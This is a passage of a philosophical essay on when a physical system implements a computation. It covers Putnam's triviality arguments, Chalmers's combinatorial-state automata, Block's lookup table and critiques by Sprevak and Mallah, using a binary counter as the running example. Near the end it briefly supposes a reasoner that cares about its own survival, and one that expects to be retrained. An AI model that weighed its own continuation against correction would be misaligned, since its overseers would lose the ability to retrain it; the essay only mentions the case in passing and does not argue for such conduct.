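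Lewis agrees that this analysis of counterfactuals is "extremely vague" and counts that as a virtue, because people use counterfactuals differently in different contexts. Lewis ranks several kinds of similarity, choosing the order that gives the answers people already accept, such as the one about Nixon. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching the actual facts perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Choosing a ranking this way is reasonable for studying ordinary speech, but it does not help much when people disagree about the answer, as they do about rocks and computation.

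Chalmers replies that strong conditionals do not depend on similarity, so we do not have to find the closest world in which the rock is in a. Whenever a system is in a, it must go into b, however different the situation is from the actual one. He compares this to the law of gravity, which holds in any circumstances. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law.

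I think this answers Putnam's objection, because a generalisation over states needs no ranking of worlds. But some vagueness remains: once we weaken "all situations" to "most" or exclude extraordinary surroundings, we have to specify which situations count.

### The same history under different laws

On every reading, we had to apply the law to a state that did not occur. We could not do this if we knew only the history of the counter's world. For example, we cannot infer what follows 11 from the list 00, 01, 01, 10, 11.

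Suppose we have the same four steps, inputs and lamp, but do not know the law. Under one law, the counter follows its update rules. A second law is the same except that a counter in 11 stays there when it receives a 1. A third law lists the whole history and puts the world in the first listed state at the start, the second after one step, and so on, whatever state it was in before. All three laws produce the same history from the same starting state.

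Now we change the second input to 1 by a local edit. Under the first law, the counter goes through 10, 11 and 00. Under the second, it goes through 10, 11 and 11. Under the third, the cells still hold 01, 10 and 11, because the input does not affect them. The first world contains a counter modulo 4, the second contains a machine that stops at 3, and in the third the cells do not count anything. So whether a world runs an algorithm depends on the whole world hypothesis, including its law, and not only on the history it produces.

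The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes a similar example by Michael Tooley, in which there are ten types of particle and so 55 kinds of two-particle meeting. Scientists have found a separate law for 54 of them, but the particles are distributed so that the last two types never meet. There might be a law that one thing would happen if they met, or a law that something else would. The counter's unused transition from 11 is like that last kind of meeting. In another example, a single particle moves through empty space at one metre per second. This might be an accident in a Newtonian world, or it might be a law that everything moves at that speed.

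Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume deny that these pairs are different possibilities, because they hold that the facts about what happens determine the laws. On Lewis's theory, for instance, the laws are the generalizations in the true description of the world that best combines simplicity and strength. Maudlin objects that a simple and striking regularity can still be an accident. If each coin toss is a matter of chance, every toss in history could come up heads. People in that world would reasonably take it to be a law that tossed coins land heads, and they would be wrong.

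We don't need to settle this dispute here, because a world hypothesis states its law explicitly. But no observation could separate two hypotheses that produce the same history. A Solomonoff reasoner can still give them different weights if one is longer than the other. A law that contains a copy of the history grows with every step, while the counter's update rules stay the same length, so in a long-lasting world the rules will have far more weight. If the history never shows whether the counter returns to 0 or stops at 3, the choice between those two laws will depend on a few bits of extra description.

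*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reports another objection, that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. The philosopher Colin Klein points out that anaesthetics seem to work by blocking processes that would otherwise have happened, not ones that would have been idle anyway. If this is right, disabling an idle connection in someone's brain should not affect their experience, even though it changes which strong conditionals are true of the brain.

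Campero and colleagues note that not everyone shares this intuition. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, treats inactive parts as important, and in a machine learning model a value of 0 can carry information. In any case, the argument is against the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so it gives no reason to drop counterfactuals from the definition of implementation. A device that shows 9 for 3 × 3 multiplies only if it would also have given the right answers to other multiplication questions.

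### A clock and a dial

Strong conditionals exclude Putnam's rock, but Chalmers shows that a rock with a clock and a dial can satisfy them for any automaton without inputs. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever its surroundings do. A dial is a part that can be in any of several states and stays in whichever one someone puts it in. Clocks are common, and even the marks on a rock might serve as a dial.

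Consider an automaton with four states and the transitions A → B, B → A, C → D and D → B. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C or D. We write [i, j] for the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. If the dial is at 1, the clock takes the system through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, which we label A, B, A and so on. To include the unused states, we set the dial to 2, label [1, 2] as C, and label the states that follow it according to the automaton's table.

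| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | B |

Each automaton state now stands for a group of physical states. A, for instance, stands for [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [4, 2] and later ones. Whichever of these the system is in, the next tick takes it to a state labelled B. The transitions from B, C and D work the same way, so all the strong conditionals hold, including those that the actual run never used. If an automaton had states that appeared in neither column, we would use a third position on the dial, and so on until every state had a label.

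The proof's only gap is that the last clock state has no successor. Chalmers fills it by assuming that the clock has infinitely many states, which is not very unrealistic for continuous systems. The proof therefore covers every automaton without inputs, however complicated its table.

Unlike Putnam's mapping, this one does not depend on what happened in a particular run. The clock would tick in any weather, and the mapping gives the right next state for every position of the dial. Supporting counterfactuals is therefore not enough to rule out trivial implementations. Chalmers concludes that the problem is with automata that have no inputs, because their structure is so simple. Each state has only one successor, so every path either repeats a cycle or leads into one, and a clock can follow any such path.

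The clock cannot follow the counter's table, because the table branches. Suppose the clock is at 2 and we have labelled that state 01. The next state has to stand for 01 if the stone receives no tap and for 10 if it receives one, but the clock goes to 3 either way.

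## Decide whether the same behaviour is enough

Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement every automaton with inputs and outputs. A system must be able to receive inputs and produce outputs, and we can't label these as freely as we label inner states, because our purposes usually restrict what may count as an input or an output. So he proposed a narrower theorem, which claims that any physical system with the right input-output behaviour realizes the automaton, whatever happens inside it.

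Chalmers compares two automata. One outputs zero on every input. The other receives a number and does an exhaustive calculation to find out whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two behave identically, so if Putnam is right that the same behaviour is enough, the simplest device that always outputs zero is also testing for primes.

Putnam concluded that if having a mind means realizing the right automaton, and everything with the right behaviour realizes that automaton, then having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. This is behaviourism, which functionalists thought they had improved on.

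### Putnam's second theorem

The proof uses the same method as the proof about the rock, except that each state now stands for the state the automaton would be in at that moment, given the inputs so far.

We can see how this fails by replacing the parity keeper's tape with a clock, so that it never repeats a state. Its state is now (t, P), where t is the clock's reading and P is the content of the working cell. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the keeper passes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 1). Putnam's method maps these states to 00, 01, 01, 10 and 11, and all four outputs are correct. But on the inputs 0, 0, 0, the keeper also reaches (3, 0), which is mapped to 10, while a counter that has received no 1s should still be in 00.

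Relabelling doesn't help, because (3, 0) follows both 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, and the counter must be in different states after these two sequences. Chalmers points out that, in general, one physical state can result from two different combinations of state and input. Putnam's method again guarantees only the transitions of the actual run.

### A record of every input

Chalmers then repairs the theorem. The problem was that two input sequences could lead to the same physical state, so he adds an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A tape that records each input is one example. Every system with an input memory, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton.

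With the dial at 1, we let the blank record stand for the automaton's starting state. For any other record, we work out on paper which state the automaton reaches after the recorded inputs, and let the record stand for that state. No two input sequences leave the same record, so no record has to stand for two different states. As with the clock, we use the dial's other positions for any states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. At each of these positions, we let the blank record stand for one such state.

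Suppose the system is in a state that stands for S and receives input I. Its record grows by I, and we have already mapped the longer record to the state the automaton enters from S on I. So every transition holds, including those for inputs that never arrive. The outputs are correct because we required the right behaviour at the start.

A dial that has no effect on the system may not be enough, because an unreachable state can require different outputs than the starting state does for the same inputs. In that case, turning the dial to 2 must change how the system responds. The counter doesn't have this problem, because a series of 1s takes it through all four of its states.

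The parity keeper in the second world behaves as the counter does, and its tape is an input memory. To map the tape to the counter's states, we count the 1s on it modulo 4. These are all the tapes with up to three symbols:

| Counter state | Tapes that stand for it | P |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | blank, 0, 00, 000 | 0 |
| 01 | 1, 01, 10, 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 11, 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 11 | 111 | 1 |

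An input of 0 adds a 0 to the tape, and the keeper stays in the same row. An input of 1 moves it to the next row, or from the last row back to the first. The output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, as in the counter. All eight transitions in the machine table therefore hold.

The keeper also passes the test that the film failed. If the second input is 1 instead of 0, the tape reads 11, 111 and 1111 after the last three steps. These readings stand for 10, 11 and 00, the same three states that the wired counter goes through.

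Strong conditionals have to hold no matter how a system reached its state, so we should also consider a keeper whose tape reads 11 while P holds 1. No run from the normal starting state produces this combination, but we can treat it as a counter that started at 1 instead of 0. That puts it in state 11, and from there its states and outputs follow the table again.

The second world therefore contains a counter modulo 4 under the definition for finite-state automata. This is hard to accept, because nothing reads the tape, and someone could cut it off without changing any output. The device records the 1s, but the grouping into fours comes only from our mapping.

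In the same way, the device that always outputs zero implements the prime tester once we add a tape and a dial. If the tape shows that 91 arrived five steps ago, the device's current state stands for whatever stage the prime tester reaches five steps after receiving 91, although the device never divides anything. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way for the definition to avoid it. A person could carry a videocamera as an input memory. If minds depended on automata of this kind, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would also be mentally alike, as long as each had a camera and a dial.

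Requiring every part that the mapping uses to affect the outputs would exclude the tape, but it would also exclude the wired counter, whose output never depends on its high cell. The same rule would exclude a machine that really did test for primes and always output zero. Chalmers leaves open whether some rule about causal relevance could work, and prefers to describe the automaton's state as a list of parts that each follow their own rule.

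### The smallest automaton with the same behaviour

The input memory lets a simple device stand for a more complicated automaton. We can also simplify an automaton without changing its behaviour by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. By a standard theorem, automata with the same behaviour all reduce to the same smallest automaton.

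In the counter, 00 and 10 are equivalent, as are 01 and 11, because the states in each pair differ only in the high cell, which never affects the output. Merging them leaves two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches between them, an input of 0 does nothing, and the output is 1 whenever the new state is odd. The parity keeper's working cell follows the same rules, so the counter and the parity keeper both implement this automaton. The prime tester reduces to a single state that always outputs zero.

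Chalmers points out a route from functionalism to behaviourism that Putnam did not mention. Suppose a system implements two automata, each of which is enough to produce its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one. Plausibly, the system's mental properties come from the simpler automaton, and the extra structure is an implementation detail. Any two systems with the same behaviour share a smallest automaton, so they would have the same mental properties, even without a camera or a dial. To avoid this conclusion, functionalists must reject either the principle about extra structure or the idea that finite-state automata are the basis of minds.

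The principle is easier to doubt than the theorem. It is reasonable when the extra structure is the wiring of a particular brand of chip. Applied to automata without parts, though, it makes everything that behaviour does not reveal irrelevant, including the prime tester's entire calculation. That comes close to assuming behaviourism from the start.

The theorem also does not make the parity keeper's working cell a counter modulo 4, because the cell still holds 0 for both 0 and 2.

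### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that behaving like an intelligent system is not enough for intelligence, even if we include everything a system would do in other circumstances. He considers the proposal that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence at all.

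The machine holds conversations of up to an hour by teletype. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string. After each further sentence from the interrogator, it finds the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far and replies in the same way. In another version, the programmers arrange the replies as a tree, with one sensible reply to each possible remark, and the machine follows the branches.

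A typist with 27 keys who types 10,000 characters in an hour can produce 27¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different strings, a number with more than 14,000 digits. Block's argument requires only that listing a response to each string be logically possible, and he extends it to robots. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a film camera and send its brain a series of black and white dots. It would then have a finite number of possible experiences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

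Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. He compares this to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop being impressed by Jones once we knew the method. Block thinks a programmed machine could do more than echo its programmers, because it might have its own ways of learning and solving problems. He also thinks Martians who behaved as we do but processed information very differently could still be intelligent.

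*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the evidence that his machine lacks intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the nature of its internal processes. Block considered the objection that a machine with old recordings could give itself away by failing to discuss the latest news. He replied that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had missed the last twenty-five years.

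The lookup table in the third world is a small version of the tree. Each sequence of inputs leads to a different place in the table, so the place works as an input memory. If we label each place with the number of 1s in the sequence that leads to it, modulo 4, the table passes the strong conditionals as the tape did, except at the places on its edge, which have no further entries.

Unlike the tape, the position in the table determines the output. So a rule that every part must make a difference to the outputs would accept the lookup table and reject the wired counter, the reverse of what most people would want.

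The table also grows much faster than the tape. A table for n steps needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries, which is more than two million for twenty steps. The tape needs only twenty squares, and the counter needs two cells. We can therefore dismiss lookup tables for long conversations as physically unrealistic, but the parity keeper's tape is short enough to build.

### Which systems should a reasoner count as itself?

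For a reasoner that searches a world hypothesis for its own algorithm, the choice between behaviour and structure affects what it expects to see. Suppose a reasoner in the counter's position has received 1, 0, 1 and gives equal weight to two worlds. In one, a wired counter has received the same inputs and will receive a 1 next. In the other, a parity keeper without a tape has received the same inputs and will receive a 0 next. If only the wired counter can be the reasoner, the reasoner should be certain that its next input is 1. If the same behaviour is enough, it should give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

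Caspar Oesterheld proposed the behaviourist answer in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), a post shared on the Alignment Forum. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* uses "phenomenological bridge" for what we have been calling a bridge hypothesis.

The argument that the same behaviour is enough is that a reasoner's choices affect the rest of the world only through its outputs. Suppose two players in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose a reasoner plays against a machine that gives the same answer as the reasoner in every possible situation, but by a different method. They will either both cooperate or both defect, so the reasoner gets $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects,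 whatever method the machine uses.

Causal decision theorists would still defect, because nothing the reasoner does can influence the machine. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares defend a theory that suits the behaviourist better. Their agents ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome, and treat all implementations of the same mathematical function as giving identical results for logical reasons. If we take "function" literally, two methods that give the same output for every input compute the same function.

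Minimisation also supports the behaviourist. It merges only states that never lead to different outputs, so the distinctions it removes could never affect the reasoner's choices. For example, no decision will ever depend on whether the high cell holds a 0 or a 1.

But the argument from outputs identifies the systems that matter to a choice, and a system can matter without being the reasoner itself. Suppose the machine always does the opposite of what the reasoner does. Defecting then guarantees $1,001,000 and cooperating guarantees nothing. The reasoner should take this into account just as carefully as if the machine always did the same, although the machine's behaviour differs from the reasoner's in every situation.

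William MacAskill gives a more ordinary example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, someone can predict your choice from your nationality without running anything like your algorithm. In the game, too, only the answer to one question matters, so systems that match the reasoner on every possible input have no special role in the argument.

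MacAskill also questions whether behaviour has an objective description. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If the sign means the opposite there, the two calculators do the same thing. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs.

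Labelling inputs and outputs is less of a problem in the game, because the payoffs depend on which lever each player physically moves, whatever anyone calls it. But someone who has only a law and a starting state must still decide which state of the lamp counts as a 1. Requiring the same behaviour removes the need to label inner states, but inputs and outputs still need labels.

People who want more than the same behaviour can reply that two systems that behave alike now may differ in what it takes to modify them. Suppose an engineer moves the lamp's wire from the counter's low cell to its high cell. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the lamp will show 0, 0, 1, 1, and the counter needs no other change. The parity keeper has no high cell, so the engineer would have to build something that reads the tape. The lookup table would need new entries.

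The lookup table and the counter also fail differently. If someone changes the table's entry for 101 to 1, the table will give the wrong output for that sequence only. If a jolt flips the counter's low cell after the third step, every later output will be wrong.

A behaviourist can reply that these are differences in behaviour, which we missed only because we restricted the inputs to 0s and 1s. If moving a wire or jolting a cell also counts as an input, the counter, the parity keeper and the lookup table no longer have the same input-output behaviour. This is a good reply, but it removes most of the difference between the two positions. The more kinds of interference with the inner parts we count as inputs, the more "the same behaviour" requires those parts to affect each other in the same way. A reasoner that expects to be retrained or repaired has a practical reason to count such interference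 as input, while one that will make a single choice and then stop has much less reason to.

Many people also think that what happens inside a system matters in itself. Suppose a reasoner can preserve either a person or a lookup table that contains every reply the person would ever give. If Block is right, a reasoner that chose the table would lose a thinking being, and it couldn't discover this by comparing their replies. This argument is about what is worth preserving, so it does not show that a reasoner must use internal structure to decide which system is making its choices. But a reasoner that cares about its own survival can't separate the two questions, because it needs to know whether it would survive as the table.

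Block thinks that the Martians could be intelligent despite their different processing, so different processing does not always rule out intelligence. According to Block, the lookup table lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem solving. He says that he wishes he could be more specific.

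## Require separately working parts

The parity keeper passed as a counter modulo 4 because the definition for finite-state automata lets us label a state by looking at the whole device at once. Chalmers responds by changing the automaton, because the states of computers and brains have many components that affect each other and he wants a definition of implementation that tests for this.

### States with components

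The state of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is a vector, or list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take a finite number of values, like a square on a Turing machine's tape. Each has its own rule, which gives its next value from the old values of all the components and the current input. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. The counter already has this form, since its state is the vector [H, L], and H and L each have their own update rule.

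CSAs are no more powerful than finite-state automata. If we give every combination of values its own label, we get a finite-state automaton that simulates the CSA. The difference is in what a physical system has to do to implement one. Chalmers sets three conditions:

- Each component of the vector corresponds to a distinct physical region of the system.
- A mapping turns the states of each region into values of its component, and similar mappings cover the inputs and outputs.
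- For every combination of component values and inputs, a strong conditional holds. Whenever the regions are, or were to be, in states that stand for that combination and the system receives that input, this causes the regions to go into states that stand for the required next values, and the system to produce the required output.

The counter has two values of H, two of L and two inputs, so it needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditionals, the same number as in the machine table. The CSA therefore adds no transitions, but it does require that the state of the region for H by itself determine which value H has.

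Many rules use only a few components. The low cell's rule uses only L and x, so we can require a narrower conditional, that the low cell goes to 1 whenever it holds 0 and a 1 arrives, whatever the high cell holds. The wired counter satisfies this. Its high cell flips exactly when the low cell holds 1 and a 1 arrives, and all eight conditionals hold.

This gives us a test we can call recombination. We take a state the H region could have in one history and a state the L region could have in another, combine them, and check whether the next step is right.

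### Causal topology

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. The pattern leaves out what the parts are made of and by what mechanism they affect each other. In the counter, the input affects both cells. The low cell affects itself, the high cell and the lamp, while the high cell affects only itself. We could replace the cells with two people who hold up cards without changing the causal topology, as long as each person responded to the input and the cards in the same way as the cell they replaced. A CSA describes a causal topology, and a system that implements the CSA has that topology.

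Chalmers uses this idea to answer Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a person who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules on paper. He concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that the room contains two causal organisations, one in the person's brain and one among the marks on the paper. The person moves the marks, but if one mark had been different, later marks would have been different too. If the right organisation is enough for a mind, there may be a second mind in the room, and asking the person whether they understand Chinese would not reveal it.

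Someone who keeps the counter's H and L on two slips of paper, and rewrites each slip by its rule whenever an input arrives, satisfies all eight conditionals, but a written record of the same run, like Schweizer's rows of symbols, does not.

### Why the parts need separate regions

Without the first condition, the definition is equivalent to the one for finite-state automata. Suppose a system implements the counter as a finite-state automaton. We can define "L is 1" as being in any physical state that stands for 01 or 11, and "H is 1" as being in any physical state that stands for 10 or 11. All eight conditionals then hold, even if the system does not have two parts, because they already held for the undivided states.

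Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with arithmetic. We can code a vector as a single number by using its components as exponents of different primes. The formula 2^H × 3^L turns the counter's states 00, 01, 10 and 11 into 1, 3, 2 and 6. The four numbers and the four vectors describe the same machine, so changing the notation can't by itself make implementation harder. This is why Sprevak considers the requirement that the components be independent the most important part of Chalmers's account.

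### The parity keeper fails

The second world contains two candidates for separate regions, the working cell P and the tape. We read L from the cell and H from the tape. H is 0 if the number of 1s on the tape, modulo 4, is 0 or 1, and H is 1 if it is 2 or 3. This gives the right states on every run from the normal start.

Now we set the cell to 1 while the tape records no 1s. The mapping puts the device in state 01, so an input of 1 should take it to 10. The cell correctly flips to 0, but the tape now records a single 1, which stands for H = 0, so the device is in 00 instead of 10.

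This failure occurs in other cases too. The table shows the result of an input of 1 for every pairing of tape and cell. The tape and cell indicate the same parity in the first four rows, as they do on a normal run, but different parities in the last four.

| 1s on the tape, modulo 4 | Cell | Stands for | Counter goes to | Keeper goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
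| 2 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 00 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 1 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 00 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 01 |

The finite-state definition could handle these mismatched pairs because its mapping could assign a label based on the tape and the cell together. Here the tape alone has to determine H.

Reading the tape in some other way would not help. When a 1 is added to any tape, H should stay as it was if the cell held 0 and flip if the cell held 1, under the counter's rule. But the cell doesn't affect the tape, so the tape is the same in both cases and can't stand for both values of H. Swapping the roles so that P stands for H fails too, because P flips on every 1, whereas H should flip only when L is 1. The keeper has no carry, and this is the first of the tests to detect that.

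The lookup table in the third world fails for a different reason. The only thing in it that changes is its place, which amounts to a record of the inputs so far. Changing any one of those inputs changes the parity, so the region for L would have to include the whole record, leaving nothing for H. The stone has the same problem because its single temperature can't be divided between L and H. The film has separate regions, because its picture shows two cells, but altering one cell in the picture doesn't change the next frame.

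A device that stores its answers can still pass. Suppose a memory chip holds the counter's eight transitions. At each step it looks up the entry for the current H, L and input, and writes the new values back into two cells. All eight conditionals hold, because changing one cell changes which entry the chip reads. Mallah (2007) argues in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* that even a computer that looks up each successor state in a huge table is a legitimate implementation, as long as it skips no steps. If it jumps to the result of many steps at once, he holds, it does not implement the original automaton.

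### A device that copies everything

Giving each component its own input memory does not save the parity keeper. Chalmers considers a system whose three components hold the strings a, b and c, which become aI, bI and cI on input I. It fails the recombination test for the same reason, because each string grows independently of the others, while the rules of an interesting CSA make its components depend on each other.

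He then describes a system that passes. On input I, every component receives a copy of all the components' states and the input, so [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI].

A two-component version is enough for the counter. Suppose the H region holds 0, the L region holds 1, and a 1 arrives. Both regions now hold the string (0, 1, 1), which records the old H, the old L and the input. In the H region, we let this string stand for 0 XOR (1 AND 1) = 1, as the counter's rule for H requires. In the L region, we let the same string stand for 1 XOR 1 = 0. If another 1 arrives, both regions will hold ((0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), 1), which stands for 11 by the same method.

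This mapping still works under recombination. If someone replaces the string in one region, the next strings will include the replacement, so we can still work out what they should stand for. Leaving the output aside, all the counter's conditionals hold. Yet the device only makes copies and never adds or carries, so all the arithmetic is in the mapping. With a suitable mapping, the same device would implement any other CSA with two components and the same inputs.

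The device has to grow exponentially to do this. With three components, the strings triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. A system that imitated a brain this way, with far more components, would reach that size in the number of steps a brain takes in a fraction of a second. He also argues that every trick of this kind must grow as fast. If the mapping supplies the rules afterwards, each region has to carry the full details of every other region, so a system with n components gets n times bigger at each step. The counter's high cell avoids this growth by keeping only the one bit that its rule produces.

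This is enough for deciding whether rocks or brains implement something, since no physically possible system is likely to grow like that. It is less reassuring for judging candidate worlds, because a hypothesis about the world can have any law. "Every region gets a copy of everything" is a very short law, so a Solomonoff reasoner could not ignore the copying world, however much space it takes up. Under this definition, the reasoner would find a great many algorithms there.

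Chalmers considers accepting the result because anything so large may really contain every computation, as Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library contains every possible book. But on reflection he thinks we should exclude these systems, and he suggests two ways to do so, though he doesn't work out the details.

The first is a uniformity clause, which requires a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition of the CSA. As it stands, this may not exclude the copying device, which uses the same mechanism at every step. The collection of strings that stand for 1 is not uniform, but to exclude the device on that basis we would have to apply the clause to groupings of strings, and we would again have to say which groupings are natural. A strict version could also exclude real computers. For example, a counter that switches to a backup circuit when it overheats uses two different mechanisms to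 carry, even though it is counting in both cases.

The second is a causal relevance clause. Requiring every component to affect the outputs would exclude the wired counter too, as we saw with the parity keeper's tape. If a component only has to affect some later state, the copying device passes, because every string becomes part of all the later ones.

A clause about what happens to differences between grouped states might work better. In the counter, two slightly different voltages that both count as 1 have almost the same effect on the next state, and the difference between them dies out. In the copying device, two strings that both stand for 1 produce different strings from then on. The parity keeper's tape also preserves such differences. We would still need to decide how much the differences must shrink, because in a real circuit they never vanish completely.

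Mallah proposes a criterion to exclude the copying device. He tries to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics by counting implementations, so counting false ones would give the wrong probabilities. His criterion is that the physical variables that determine the other components must not reveal the value of a given component at the same time step. The copying device fails this test because both regions hold the same string, so the variables that determine one region's string also reveal the other's.

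This criterion excludes the copying device, but it also seems to exclude some genuine implementations. Suppose a CSA has two components that both store the latest input. After the first step, anyone who knows the rules can tell the value of one from the other, although each is a separate cell doing what its rule requires. The criterion could ignore what we know from the rules, but then it is not clear that it would still exclude the copying device, because there too we need the rules to know that the strings match.

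### Parts that move

The region condition also excludes systems that it should include. Chalmers's example is virtual memory, in which a computer stores data wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its location. A component's value may move from one chip to another, so the component has no fixed region. Sprevak adds cases in which components share one region. Signals at different radio frequencies can occupy the same space, and in the mercury delay lines of early computers, pulses travelled through the same tube and differed only in timing.

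Mallah allows components to share physical variables if they are physically independent in another way. In a grid of squares with exactly one lit, the row and column numbers of the lit square both depend on the whole grid. Mallah counts them as independent because we can still read off the row after shuffling the columns, and the column after shuffling the rows. If the squares were in a single line, we could not get two components by arranging them into rows and columns afterwards. So the physical description must specify how the variables are arranged. Mallah accepts this and assumes that physical systems have one privileged description, such as positions in space.

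Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition. In the first stage, the computer with virtual memory implements, under ordinary conditions, a complicated combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) whose components include the memory cells and the pointers. In the second, we derive the simpler CSA from the complicated one by following the pointers, which is a purely mathematical step. The advantage is that all questions about causes belong to the first stage.

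But the result then depends on which mathematical relations we allow. The parity keeper and its tape also implement a CSA, with one component for the cell and one for each square of the tape. Counting the 1s modulo 4 relates that CSA to the counter, so if we allow this relation, the keeper counts modulo 4 after all. Following a pointer seems different because the computer itself uses the pointer to find the data, while the keeper never counts the 1s. A definition of the second stage would have to include something like this, and "uses" is a causal term.

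### Objections from Brown and Sprevak

Brown (2004), in *Implementation and Indeterminacy*, objects that CSAs are too powerful to be a model of computation in the usual sense, partly because they can perform any computation in a single step. The definition lets a component's rule be any function of the whole vector. For example, a CSA could store the binary digits of a number in separate components and have one more component that goes to 1 if the number is prime. It would test for primes in one step without specifying a method. Brown also argues that CSAs can "compute" the uncomputable without added restrictions. This is possible only with infinite vectors, since the rule for a finite vector is always a finite table. Chalmers's definition permits infinite vectors, though he sticks to the finite case.

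A system passes only if it really gets from the digits to the answer in one step, so the single-step objection does not make implementation easier. The objection does show that a CSA can leave out the method, which bears on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Chalmers's narrower conditionals partly remedy this omission. If each rule may use only a few components, as in the counter, a machine has to reach a complicated result through intermediate states.

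Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, adds that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations, much like those Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. This matters for one of Chalmers's proposals about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, who have minds but can neither receive inputs nor produce outputs in the ordinary way. He proposes that they have minds because of how the parts of their brains interact, which a CSA can describe without mentioning inputs.

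To see how a trivial case could arise, suppose the counter's input is always 1, so it simply counts. We build two regions that hold the starting values of H and L. At the first step, each region copies both values. After that, the regions don't interact, and each only runs a clock. A region that holds the starting values 01 and a clock reading of 3 represents the count three steps after 1, which is 0. The regions go through the right sequence from any starting state, and they hardly grow.

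This device passes if we vary only the starting state. It fails the recombination test, because changing the values stored in the L region partway through doesn't affect the clock in the H region. So it fails Chalmers's conditional, which covers every combination of states that stand for something, however the combination came about. Anyone who relaxes "every combination" to "every starting state" will have to accept that the device runs the computation.

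Sprevak raises three challenges, about generality, the mapping and triviality. The first is that CSAs can't express every kind of machine without loss. For example, translating a Turing machine into a CSA erases the difference between its tape and control unit. The second is that Chalmers does not explain what a mapping is. If it is a relation between physical states and mathematical objects, we seem committed to the existence of mathematical objects, and if it depends on minds, so does computation. This is a fair point about the philosophy of mathematics, but as Sprevak acknowledges, the same problem arises wherever people use mappings. Someone who already has a world hypothesis has accepted a mathematical description of the world, so a mapping adds no new kind of object.

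The third and most serious challenge is that Putnam's argument still works when the parts must be separate regions. Sprevak picks out several adjoining regions of an object such as a rock. Each region is itself an open system, so we can use Putnam's method to map it to the states of any automaton. If we then treat whatever happens at the borders as signals between the regions, the rock as a whole goes through the state vectors of any CSA we like. Sprevak says it is not hard to make the transitions hold counterfactually as well.

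That last step looks harder than Sprevak suggests. Suppose two neighbouring patches of the rock stand for H and L, and we change only the L patch, from a state that stands for 0 to one that stands for 1. If a 1 arrives, the H patch now has to flip instead of staying the same, but a mapping drawn up from one run doesn't make it flip. If the H patch ignores the change, the rock fails as the parity keeper did. If it keeps a full record of its neighbour, the rock has to grow like the copying device. Otherwise, the H patch must respond only to whether the L patch stands for 0 or 1, and then the rock contains a working carry mechanism. So Sprevak's argument defeats a definition that requires only separate regions, but not one that also requires every recombination to work. More recently, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a stronger triviality result for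 neural networks.

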